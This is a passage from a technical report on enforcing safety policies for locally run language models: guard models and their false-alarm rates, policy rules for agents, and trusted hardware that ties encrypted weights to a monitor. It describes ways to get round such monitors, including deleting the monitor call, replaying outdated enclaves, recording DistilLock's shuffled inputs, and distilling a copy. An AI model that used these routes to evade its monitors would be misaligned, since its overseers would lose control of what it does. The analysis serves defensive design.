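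Memory is the larger obstacle on a user's device. Even at 4 bits per weight, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs more than 10 gigabytes, on top of the memory used by the assistant it supervises. A guard model with a built-in list can be far smaller. In 2024, Meta compressed a version of Llama Guard to 440 megabytes and ran it on the main processor of an ordinary Android phone. The compressed model took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote at least 30 a second. Meta found it about as accurate as the uncompressed version, which was roughly seven times the size. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the delay comes from reading the text, and checking both the question and the answer adds this delay twice.

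Operating system makers build filters around their own small models. When Apple opened its on-device model to app developers in 2025, it included guardrails that check both the prompt and the reply and return an error to the app if either fails. Google's Android service for its Gemini Nano model also runs safety filters. Microsoft's filter for Phi Silica, a small model built into some Windows PCs, covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and lets developers set the severity allowed for prompts and replies in each category. The platform company defines the categories and the app developer adjusts the available settings, so the device's owner has little say. The filters cover only the company's own model service, so they don't apply if a teenager runs a downloaded model in Ollama.

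### Why most alarms can be false

A guard model that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a household sends 10,000 requests, 1% of them unsafe, and the guard model catches 90% of the unsafe requests but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It would correctly flag 90 requests and wrongly flag 495.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
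| Safe requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. The false alarms win because safe requests outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so that a small error rate on the large group produces more cases than a high success rate on the small one. In general, if *p* is the share of unsafe requests, *r* the share of those that the guard catches and *f* the share of safe requests it wrongly flags, the fraction of correct alarms is

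*pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half of the alarms in this household to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If only one request in a thousand were unsafe, which may be more realistic for most families, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct at the original error rates.

False alarms matter for the governor in Sokhansanj's proposal, which would interrupt the model at every alarm. At 50 requests a day, a household would make the 10,000 requests in 200 days and get about three alarms a day, five in six of them false. As with permission prompts, the family will probably stop reading the alarms, including the correct ones.

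A second check can reduce false alarms. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to its slower reasoning model. Suppose a second guard reviews the 585 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and clears 90% of the false ones. About 81 real and 50 false alarms remain, so roughly 62% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the household's missed requests rise from 10 to 19. The calculation also assumes that the second guard makes different mistakes from the first, which is optimistic if both learned from similar data.

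The response can also depend on the stakes. The guard can be oversensitive when it only adds a helpline number to a reply, because a false alarm does almost no harm. It must be less sensitive when the response is to lock a clinician out of her notes.

### Writing and changing a policy

Suppose the mother wants three rules: the agent must stay out of the tax folder, it must ask before it emails anyone, and the assistant must never coach her son through a dangerous stunt. The first belongs in the sandbox's configuration file. She could write the second as a Progent rule in JSON Schema, a standard data format, and the third in plain English for a guard model. None of these tools can read another's format. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tools for open models often duplicate each other and fail to work together, which raises costs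 for developers who don't get the filters built into most cloud services.

The formats also differ in how well people can check them. Progent includes a tool that finds rules with overlapping conditions. For a policy in English, the best available advice comes from ROOST and OpenAI, which suggest leaving out words such as "generally" and "usually" and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

When two rules in a Progent policy conflict, the one that forbids a call overrides the one that allows it. Several people can contribute policies, which Progent ranks. It applies the highest-ranked policy first, then uses each lower one only for calls that the policies above it left undecided. If the mother's top-ranked policy forbids access to the tax folder, neither her son's policy nor one written for a particular task can restore it. An explicit permission in the top policy also overrides the policies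 below, so if she allows all email, her son's stricter rule for his own messages never applies. The top policy should therefore contain mostly prohibitions and leave permissions to the ones below.

Separate monitors are simpler to combine than rules in a single guard model's written policy. If each monitor can block an action on its own, together they enforce all of their policies, as Schneider showed. Their false alarms also add up. Two guard models that each wrongly flag 5% of safe requests will together flag almost 10% if their errors are independent. With a single guard model, the policy's author has to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and the model will probably comply.

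After Progent blocks a call, it can end the session, ask the user, or return an error and let the agent look for another way. By default, it returns an error with the reason for the refusal. This lets harmless work continue, but a hijacked agent can learn from the reason what to change before it tries again, so the system should involve a person after repeated refusals.

An override should allow only what is needed. Permission to upload one file once is much safer than general permission to upload files. The runtime should log the blocked action, the rule, the policy version and the person who approved the exception, and it should keep the log where the agent can't alter it. Logging every blocked message creates a privacy problem, because the log becomes a partial transcript of the user's conversations. For most purposes, it would be enough to record the rule and the time.

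Policy updates are easiest to control when the policy is written as symbolic rules. Progent's solver compares policies during a task, and the same comparison could vet a new version from a software supplier. The device could install the update automatically if it permits nothing new, and otherwise ask the owner. No solver can do this for a policy written in English, so the practical substitute is to run the old and new versions on saved examples and read the cases where the verdicts differ. This test is also worth repeating when the guard model changes, since new weights can produce different verdicts under the same policy. The log should therefore identify both the guard model and the policy, although an outsider would need remote attestation for proof that the logged model actually ran.

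## How can hardware tie a model's weights to its safety checks?

If a device's owner can uninstall the monitor, the provider can impose a policy on her only by making the model unusable without it. The main proposal is to encrypt the weights before distributing them and give the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that has loaded both the monitor and the inference engine. Companies can already build most of this on servers. On phones and laptops, the necessary hardware is usually either missing or closed to other companies' models.

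### Why software can't bind an owner with administrator rights

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe the obvious way to put a lock on a model file. The provider wraps the model *M* in a program that takes the user's request *x* and a permission *p*, which only the provider can sign. The program returns

*M*(*x*) if *p* is a valid signature for *x*, and nothing otherwise.

The owner can't forge the signature, but she can open the program, delete the test and keep *M*, just as she could delete the call to a content filter.

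Encrypting the weights in software only delays a user who wants to extract them. The inference engine has to decrypt the weights into memory before it can compute with them, and an administrator can read the memory of any ordinary program. The provider could install a kernel driver to block this, but the user could load another driver that disables it. For this reason, the designs in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running models in trusted execution environments (TEEs), rely on hardware.

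The provider could also scramble the program to hide the test. This barely slows the program, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such scrambling eventually. They prove that one theoretical form of it would be secure, but nobody can yet apply it to a large model. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would also work in principle, but it often makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and the provider has to decrypt every answer.

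A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the machine's owner can't look inside. The processor blocks even the kernel from accessing it and disables debuggers there. The processor also holds a signing key that the owner can't extract, so it can sign a statement of what the TEE has loaded. She can still switch the machine off or refuse to start the TEE. She could also attack the chip physically, which is harder to rule out when the machine is in her possession.

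### The scheme step by step

Suppose a company wants its assistant to refuse to write ransomware on every laptop. It could combine the key release that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe with a runtime monitor, which their design doesn't include:

1. The provider encrypts the weights. Anyone can download and copy the encrypted file, but the key stays on a server that the provider controls.
2. The laptop starts a TEE and loads a program containing the inference engine and the monitor. The program holds no secrets, because the owner could find them by taking it apart, so the provider can publish its source code.
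3. The TEE proves what it has loaded. The processor measures the program, including the monitor and its policy, and signs the result. The TEE also creates a new pair of keys and includes the public one in the signed evidence.
4. The provider's server compares the measurement with its list of approved versions. If it finds a match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The laptop's operating system passes the message along but can't read it.
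5. The TEE decrypts the weights, and they exist in readable form only in its protected memory.
6. The monitor checks every request before the model receives it and every reply before it leaves the TEE. The program offers no other way to reach the model.

If the owner deletes the call to the monitor, the program's measurement changes and the server doesn't send the key. Without the key, the altered program can't decrypt the model's weights. If she tries to alter the approved program after it receives the key, the processor blocks the change.

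Encrypting the weights can't impose a policy if they are already public, because the owner can run the public copy without the key. The TEE can still load the public model and prove that it did so, which is enough for a proven policy such as the school's homework filter. A policy imposed on a secret model also becomes unenforceable once anyone extracts the weights from a single device and posts them online.

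Every chip that handles readable weights also has to be inside the protected area. That usually includes the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a GPU with its own TEE. The alternative is to reserve an ordinary GPU for the main processor's TEE, but they warn that this isn't fully secure because data travels between the two chips unencrypted.

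The provider has to keep its list of approved versions current, because an attacker can run an old version with a known bug, let it obtain the key, and then use the bug to run her own code next to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an *enclave* is another name for a TEE or the program inside it). The provider can stop this attack by removing the old version from the list. Removing versions also gives the provider some of the power to withdraw a model that it would lose by releasing the weights openly.

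The provider can withdraw a version only if the TEE has to request the key each time it starts, but many people want a local model because it works offline. The TEE could instead store the key in a form that only the same program on the same chip can recover. The assistant would then work offline, but the provider could no longer withdraw a flawed version from that laptop. A key that expires after a month might be a reasonable compromise, although the TEE would need a clock that the owner can't turn back.

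### What a buyer can use in late 2026

Several technologies isolate code from the operating system, but they differ in how much they isolate and who may put code inside.

| Technology | What it isolates | Where it is sold | Can another company run its model there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" that runs beside the main operating system | Nearly all Android phones | Not without the device or chip maker, which decides what runs there |
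| Arm CCA | Whole virtual machines, called realms | Part of newer Arm designs; few products so far | No phone maker seems to offer it to app developers |
| Android's protected virtual machines | A virtual machine whose memory Android can't read | Recent Pixels and some other phones | Android has so far reserved them mainly for the phone maker's own and pre-installed software |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | A small separate processor for keys and for fingerprint and face data | iPhones, iPads and Macs | No. Apps can ask it to create and use keys, but only Apple's code runs on it |
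| Intel SGX | Part of a single program | Xeon server processors and older PCs | Yes, but not on new consumer PCs |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Xeon server processors | Yes, on servers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | EPYC server processors | Yes, on servers |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | The GPU's memory and its traffic with the processor's TEE | Data-centre GPUs | Yes, together with a server processor's TEE |

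On phones, the main obstacle is getting the manufacturer's permission. Apple, Google or Samsung could protect their own models with hardware they control, but a smaller model company would need an agreement with each manufacturer. Apple's Secure Enclave is also far too small to run a language model, so it could protect the decryption key but not the decrypted weights.

PCs used to be more open to outside developers, who could use SGX to create enclaves on ordinary Intel laptops. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors starting with the 11th generation, but kept it in Xeon. The software that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC relied on SGX, so those discs don't play on newer Intel machines. A provider that had tied its model to SGX would have had the same problem.

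The closest substitute on a new Windows laptop is probably a VBS enclave, which outside developers can use. The Windows hypervisor, rather than a dedicated hardware feature, keeps the rest of the system out of the enclave's memory. The enclave can protect a small model or a key, but it runs on the main processor, and any weights it sends to the graphics card lose that protection.

NVIDIA's consumer graphics cards don't support confidential computing. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper generation and continued it in Blackwell. Its *Supported Platforms* page lists the H100, H200 and B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no GeForce card, even though the GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards are also Blackwell products. The DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI, also lacks the feature, according to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX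 Spark / GB10*. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, lists the workstation editions of the RTX Pro 6000 as "expected", which would bring the feature to expensive desktop machines.

In October 2026, a clinic that buys a server can use the complete scheme for a large model from an outside company, but someone who buys an ordinary phone, laptop or graphics card can't.

### OML's permission strings

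The "owner" in *OML* is the model's owner, who wants to let people download the model and still charge for its use. In the TEE version, the user's software computes a short code from each request, such as a cryptographic hash, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, they sign the code and return the result as a *permission string*. The user passes the request and the string to the TEE, which checks that they match before it runs the model. Each string works for only one request, so the owner can bill for each answer or cut off a customer who breaks the licence.

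Cheng and colleagues also want models to be "loyal", meaning that they refuse requests that violate the provider's safety rules before any computation takes place. Permission strings seem poorly suited to this because the provider can learn almost nothing about a request from a hash, so it can't distinguish a request for a recipe from one for ransomware. Either the user has to reveal the request, which defeats the purpose of a local model, or a monitor inside the TEE has to decide.

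OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unreported use after it happens rather than blocking it in advance, and it uses no TEE. They train the model to give fixed answers to unusual secret questions, and these question-answer pairs are called *fingerprints*. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report each use. Inspectors then probe public services with the secret questions. If a service gives the secret answer but its host hasn't reported the request, the host loses its deposit. If a host leaves a fraction *α* of requests unreported, the chance that *n* independent probes all miss it is (1 − *α*)^*n*. For a host that hides 10% of its requests, 50 probes would all miss it only about 0.5% of the time.

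A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no change in accuracy. Fingerprinting may work well against a dishonest hosting company, but it doesn't help with the family laptop, because no inspector can send questions to a model that only the family uses.

### DistilLock's scrambled weights

*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A hospital might want a small model trained on its own notes, but it can't upload the notes, and the teacher's provider doesn't want to hand over the weights. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang et al., 2025) puts the teacher on the hospital's machine in a form that works only with an enclave's help.

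Running the whole model in a TEE on the main processor would be very slow, so DistilLock leaves nearly all the work to an unprotected GPU and scrambles the weights. For example, suppose the model multiplies the inputs (2, 5) by the weights (10, 3) and adds the results, which gives 2 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 35. If the provider swaps the weights to (3, 10), the same inputs give 56 instead. If the TEE also swaps the inputs to (5, 2), the answer is 35 again.

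DistilLock does this with thousands of numbers. If *π* is the secret shuffle, written as a matrix, the provider ships *π*ᵀ*W* instead of the weights *W*, and the enclave turns the input *x* into *xπ*. The GPU then computes

(*xπ*)(*π*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*,

because *π* and *π*ᵀ cancel out. The provider scrambles the later layers so that each one passes on its output in the shuffled order. The enclave therefore has to act only at the start, and it does less than 1.2% of the arithmetic.

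Mohanty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the scrambled weights as a starting point for training a copy. On an easy science quiz, an attacker with the real weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74%, while one with the scrambled weights scored 25%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions. Averaged over four models and eight tasks, the scrambled weights were no more useful than random ones.

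They also argue that nobody could guess the shuffle, since a model with *d* numbers per token has *d*! possible orders. But the published equations suggest an easier attack that the experiments don't cover. The enclave sends the GPU the shuffled numbers for each token, and these are always the same for a given token. An authorised user could record them for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, and then use this table to run the scrambled model without the enclave, bypassing any monitor inside it.

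The prototype uses SGX, which Mohanty and colleagues describe as readily available on edge processors. SGX is no longer readily available on new consumer PCs, but the method could work with another kind of TEE.

### Licences tied to one device

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a licence that works on only one machine. The device's security hardware sends evidence of its identity to the vendor's licensing server. The server checks this evidence against the manufacturer's certificates and returns the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this device can recover it. Someone who copies the encrypted weights and the licence to another laptop can't use them there.

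After the hardware recovers the key, the software loads the weights into the inference engine without saving them to disk. Vinjam and Narukulla don't say whether the engine runs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). If it runs as an ordinary program, the owner can read the weights from its memory. Two of the components they name, Apple's Secure Enclave and the TPM (a security chip found in most PCs), can protect keys but can't hold a running language model. The licence would therefore stop casual copying, but not an owner who can use a debugger.

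### The designs for servers

A guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs considers three parties that don't trust one another: the company that owns the model, the customer who owns the data, and the operator of the machine. The guide treats secrecy for the weights and secrecy for the data as separate goals, and a system can provide either or both. It covers cloud servers and models that a provider installs on a customer's premises.

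The program in the enclave handles all parties' secrets, so they all need to know what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file. The customer can then compile the published code and check that its measurement matches the one the hardware reports.

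The key server is a weak point. If the provider keeps the key in an ordinary cloud account, an intruder who takes over that account can edit the release rules and decrypt the weights without breaching the enclave. For models that would be dangerous if stolen, the guide follows a RAND report and recommends creating and keeping the key inside a TEE.

NVIDIA's reference architecture is for companies that want to deploy their proprietary models on servers that their customers control. A confidential virtual machine holds the inference software and works with a protected GPU. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who has to trust whom:

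- The model provider supplies the contents of the virtual machine and decides which versions may receive the key. It gets no access to the customer's stored data or operational logs.
- The customer decides who may use the model, what data goes in, and what happens to outputs and logs. It never sees the weights.
- The platform operator runs the hardware and can shut it down, but can't read the weights or the virtual machine's memory.
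- A key-release authority checks the evidence and hands out keys. The whole arrangement fails if its administrator is dishonest or an attacker takes over the account.

The architecture doesn't protect the customer from a malicious virtual machine supplied by the provider, and it treats physical attacks as out of scope. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a guarded server room, but less so for the family laptop, because the mother is customer, operator and user at once and has physical access to it.

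### Turning property protection into safety enforcement

The designs mainly protect the provider's property and the user's data.

| Design | Provider's property | User's data | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML with a TEE | Yes | Mostly. The provider receives a code for each request | Only if the TEE also contains a monitor |
| DistilLock | Yes in the published tests, but recorded inputs may defeat it | Yes, it stays on the device | No. The finished student model has no restrictions |
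| Device-bound licences | Against copying to other devices | Yes, if the model runs locally | No |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if the system includes that goal | Indirectly, by making dangerous weights harder to steal |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes, from the operator and other outsiders | No. The customer's own policy governs how applications use the model |

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, similarly separates model theft from large-scale misuse. He argues for governing AI through hardware, but his table of threats lists TEE protection of weights as a defense against theft. Against misuse, he lists limits on computation, output filters, international safety standards and legal liability.

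The server designs could enforce safety rules with a fairly small change. In NVIDIA's architecture, the provider already controls the contents of the virtual machine and the conditions for releasing the key. It could put a monitor in the virtual machine and release the key only to versions that contain it. A provider that already encrypts its weights to protect its revenue would need to add only the monitor, which would use some memory and processing time.

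The monitor makes the privacy promise harder to keep, however. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the enclave do nothing with the user's data beyond what inference needs. A monitor that only blocks replies stays close to that rule, but one that reports the user to the provider breaks it and would give her good reason to avoid the product. If the source code is open, she can at least check whether the monitor reports her. She can also put the whole TEE in a sandbox and cut its network connection once it has the key.

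The owner could still configure part of the policy. The provider would include its own prohibitions in the measured program, and the mother could load further restrictions after it starts, such as a ban on coaching her son through stunts. Her settings could only add restrictions, so the provider wouldn't need to approve them.

Even a TEE that works perfectly can't stop an owner from learning from the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this under simplified assumptions. An attacker can probably train a copy with an average error of at most *ε* once she has

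*N* ≥ *C*(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

answers, where *d* measures how complex the model is, *δ* is the accepted chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. For a large language model *d* is enormous, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The provider can limit the number of answers, but a limit is a nuisance for someone who runs the model on her own laptop all day.

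The monitor would keep forbidden replies out of her training data, so the copy wouldn't learn to write ransomware directly from them. But it could learn much of the original's general programming skill, and she could then fine-tune it on malware from elsewhere. The copy would be an ordinary file of weights on her disk, which she could run without a key from the provider.

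## Can a language model run inside protected hardware at a usable speed?

A provider that ties its weights to a monitor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to run the whole model there too. Most TEEs were designed for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint, while a language model needs gigabytes of memory and a fast accelerator. With careful engineering, a protected model can run almost as fast as an unprotected one, but so far engineers have achieved this mostly on research boards and servers.

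### Why the simple approach is slow

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the delays caused by simply moving a model into the secure world of Arm TrustZone, the TEE in nearly all Android phones. They ran an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama-3-8B on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with a Rockchip processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The move added 11.6 seconds at start-up, and the model then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt (roughly 400 words).

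Memory causes much of the start-up delay. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of physical memory, and each has to be one unbroken block. Device makers usually reserve such blocks at boot, but reserving the 8 or so gigabytes this model needs would make half of the board's memory permanently unavailable to other programs. If the TEE reserves the memory only when someone uses the model, the operating system first has to move other programs' data, which takes up to 4.2 seconds. The weights also have to be encrypted in storage, because the ordinary operating system can read the files there. Decrypting them takes 0.9 seconds, and starting the inference engine takes 2.3 seconds. Reading the file takes most of the remaining time.

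The 164 seconds have a different cause, which is that a protected model has to run on the main processor. Many phones also have a *neural processing unit* (NPU), an accelerator for the arithmetic that AI models use, but device makers leave it outside the secure world because photo and camera apps need it. On this board, the NPU makes Llama process a prompt 12.5 times faster. It makes writing the reply only 1.3 times faster, because the model produces one token at a time and leaves most of the NPU idle.

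To use the NPU safely, the TEE needs a driver, the software that operates a device. Rockchip's driver and the parts of Linux it depends on total over 60,000 lines of code, whereas the prototype's secure operating system began with 17,000. All of this code would join the trusted computing base, where a single bug could expose the weights. More than quadrupling that base is hard to justify, although Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, warn against judging two TEEs by its size alone. Sharing one NPU between two complete drivers would also be slow, because the next driver has to set up the device again at each handover, which takes 32 milliseconds.

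### Loading the model while it runs

TZ-LLM, the system that Wang, Shi and colleagues built, begins computing before it has loaded the whole model. A language model consists of layers that run in a fixed order, so the software always knows which weights it will need next. While the NPU works on one layer, the main processor and the storage drive prepare the following ones. The researchers call this *pipelined restoration*. Each portion of the weights goes through four steps:

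1. The ordinary operating system frees a block of memory directly after the blocks the model already has.
2. The storage drive copies the encrypted weights into that block.
3. The TEE checks that the block is in the right place and closes it to the ordinary system.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights, and the layer can run.

Freeing memory, decrypting and some of the model's arithmetic compete for the main processor. TZ-LLM gives priority to any computation that is ready to run, and otherwise prepares the earliest layer whose weights are not ready. It divides the preparation into small pieces so that it can interrupt this work when a computation becomes ready.

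After a reply, the TEE can keep some weights in memory for the next request. It keeps the earliest layers because it can load the later ones while the earliest ones run. If other apps need memory, it releases the last of those layers first, which also leaves the protected memory in one continuous block. The system also saves a snapshot of the engine after its first start, which avoids most of the 2.3 seconds that starting it would otherwise take.

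TZ-LLM's method suits models that use all their weights for every token. Some models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. TZ-LLM can't predict which experts a prompt will need, so it loads them all.

### Splitting the driver

TZ-LLM leaves most of the NPU driver in the ordinary operating system, which still manages power and decides which job runs next. The secure world gets only the part that starts a job and receives the result, about 1,000 lines of code.

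When the model needs the NPU, it places an empty stand-in job in the ordinary queue. When that job's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands the NPU to the secure driver. The secure driver first blocks the ordinary system from the NPU's controls, then waits for any unfinished job to end, and only then lets the NPU access the protected memory. In any other order, a leftover job could copy the weights out. The secure driver also numbers its jobs so that a hostile operating system can't repeat or reorder them. A device owner could still make the system refuse to run them, but this would only disable the assistant.

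### What protection costs on the board

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on chats, chat summaries and tasks in which the model operates a phone app. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected version that also loads its weights from storage for each request. Protection lengthened the average wait for the first token by 5.2–28.3%, depending on the model and the task, and the models then wrote their replies 1.3–4.9% more slowly.

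The difference is larger when TZ-LLM is compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory. TZ-LLM's wait was then 8.1–21.2% longer on the summaries and app tasks. On the chats, the reported overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times, because their shorter prompts need too little computation to cover the loading time. Keeping more layers in the TEE's memory between requests would reduce this overhead but leave less memory for other apps.

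Percentages are also a poor measure of whether the assistant is pleasant to use. In the reported measurements, Llama-3-8B with the NPU needs about 13 seconds for a 512-token prompt without protection and roughly 15 with it. Most people would find both slow. A faster chip or a smaller model would help more than removing the protection.

The test board has a PC-style solid-state drive, and a phone with slower storage would probably take longer to load the weights. However, the researchers made the test harder by filling the memory with other work so that the TEE's memory requests would be slow. They didn't test a commercial phone or report the effect on battery life. They also excluded physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing that reveal secrets indirectly) from the threats they considered, and TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. The secure operating system needs only about 100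 lines of changes, but on most phones only the manufacturer could install them.

### Keeping only part of the model inside

Other researchers leave the accelerator outside the TEE and put only a small part of the model inside. An ordinary GPU or NPU runs the rest with disguised weights, as in DistilLock's shuffling scheme. TBNet, which Gomes describes, instead builds a substitute model with one branch inside the TEE and another outside. Information passes into the TEE's branch but not back out, and the design needs up to 2.45 times less secure memory than running the whole model inside the TEE.

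Quantization complicates many of these schemes. A typical disguise changes each weight with secret numbers whose effect the TEE later cancels. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the disguised weight may not fit without rounding, and the TEE can't cancel the rounding errors. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite one design, TSQP, that solves the problem by training the model with quantization in mind, but this adds work for the provider. A small device can hardly do without quantization, since at 16 bits the weights of Llama-3-8B alone would fill the board's 16 gigabytes of memory.

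Published schemes for splitting a model between protected and ordinary hardware have also leaked information they were meant to hide, partly because an attacker can use similar public models to reconstruct the protected parts. Such a leak would defeat an imposed policy and harm the provider's business.

### Protected graphics processors

On servers, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can join the protected area, so the whole model can stay inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this feature needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and that the processor and GPU encrypt everything they send each other. The trusted computing base therefore includes a complete guest operating system and the GPU's firmware. Much of the firmware is closed, so outsiders can't inspect it as they could TZ-LLM's small driver.

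Protection doesn't slow the GPU's calculations, but it does slow communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that giving a B200 GPU one job takes 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. Writing a single token can involve nearly 200 jobs. In a simulation of that work, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the jobs one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single recorded bundle.

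Software settings strongly affect how much protection slows a model. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of real models, protection reduced output by about 1–3% on well-configured systems, but by 30–40% in some standard configurations. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they changed only the protection between paired runs on the same machine, and they report the bad configurations too. Protection also reserved 700 megabytes of GPU memory, which hardly matters on a card with 183 gigabytes.

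Results on the older H100 vary more. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured performance losses of 4–8% with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses with two other models under a steady stream of requests. The wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger, while total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. (They report the drops in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the protected system's output instead of the unprotected system's.) They didn't trace the delay to a particular component, so it's unclear how much better settings would reduce it.

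A household would tend towards the high-overhead end of these ranges, because a person at home usually sends one short request at a time. A busy server processes many requests together in a *batch*, which spreads the fixed communication overhead across them. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's H200 the overhead is high for small batches and short inputs and shrinks as they grow.

That household can't buy a consumer card with the feature. Even if it could, the laptop's processor would also have to run a confidential virtual machine, as Intel's and AMD's server chips can.

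### A speed-up that protection can't explain

A model can also run inside a TEE on a server's main processor, without a GPU. The usual choice is Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Gomes reports that TDX makes small models faster, with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) generating 25.67 tokens per second under TDX and 10.25 without it. This would be odd, since the same processor also has to handle TDX's encryption and checks.

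The figures come from Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*. They tested three sizes of the model:

| Model size | Under TDX (tokens per second) | Processor alone | With an unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25.67 | 10.25 | 202.88 |
| 7 billion | 6.42 | 8.53 | 117.02 |
| 14 billion | 3.44 | 7.13 | 69.14 |

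The two processor columns come from different set-ups. For the TDX runs, Dong and Wang started the Ollama engine directly in a protected virtual machine. For the others, they ran it in a Docker container on the host, with processor and memory limits meant to imitate the virtual machine. They don't report how many threads the engine used or whether it stayed on one of the server's two processors.

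It's also unclear what resources the protected model had. The caption to their results lists 32 processor cores and 100 gigabytes of memory, but the text reports almost the same speed, 25.71 tokens per second, with 62 cores and 510 gigabytes. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025), a companion paper, repeats the 25.67 figure and lists the larger configuration.

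The unprotected results look wrong even on their own. To write each token, the processor must read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, so a model about nine times as large should be several times slower. Between the smallest model and the largest, speed fell by a factor of 7.5 under TDX but only 1.4 in the unprotected container. Something other than model size was probably slowing the small model in the container, such as threads waiting for one another. The companion paper reports a stranger case, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ran unprotected at 2.71 tokens per second, less than a third of the speed of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

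Dong and Wang suggest that TDX's "optimized CPU execution" might explain the gain, but they don't test this. A poor baseline is a much simpler explanation, and the comparison doesn't show that TDX speeds anything up. The slower TDX results for the larger models don't reliably measure its overhead either.

Chrapek and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, partly on the same type of processor. They kept the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one of the server's two processors and compared TDX with both an unprotected machine and an ordinary virtual machine. TDX reduced performance by 5.5–10.7% relative to the unprotected machine and 3–7% relative to the virtual machine, so part of the loss comes from virtualization rather than the protection. Intel supplied the hardware and gave feedback, but one would expect encryption to cause some slowdown.

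When the model used both processors, the loss rose to 12–24%. In another test, a setting that divides each processor's memory into zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, because TDX placed data in the wrong zone. Details that Dong and Wang leave out can therefore affect speed more than the protection they were trying to measure.

Gomes's broader point, that TEEs on main processors can already run small models, doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. In the companion paper, storing the smallest model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raised its speed under TDX from 8.89 to 25.67 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. That gain is far larger than any slowdown TDX could plausibly cause.

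### What a guard model adds

A provider that uses a guard model to impose a policy has to fit both the guard and the assistant into secure memory. None of these studies measured such a pair, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate.

The weights of the assistant, an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, take up 7.9 gigabytes on the Orange Pi board. Meta's smallest compressed Llama Guard would add 0.44 gigabytes, or about 6%, and an 8-bit guard model with 1.1 billion parameters would add about 1 gigabyte. A guard as large as the assistant would bring the total to almost all of the board's 16 gigabytes of memory. Even the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model needs more memory than the assistant. Each model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

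Most of the added time goes to processing the guard's input, and it grows roughly in proportion to the guard's parameter count. If Llama-3-8B takes 13 seconds to process 512 tokens on the NPU, a 1.1-billion-parameter guard should take about 2 seconds. Checking a prompt and a reply of 512 tokens each would then add about 4 seconds, or around 26 seconds with a guard the size of the assistant.

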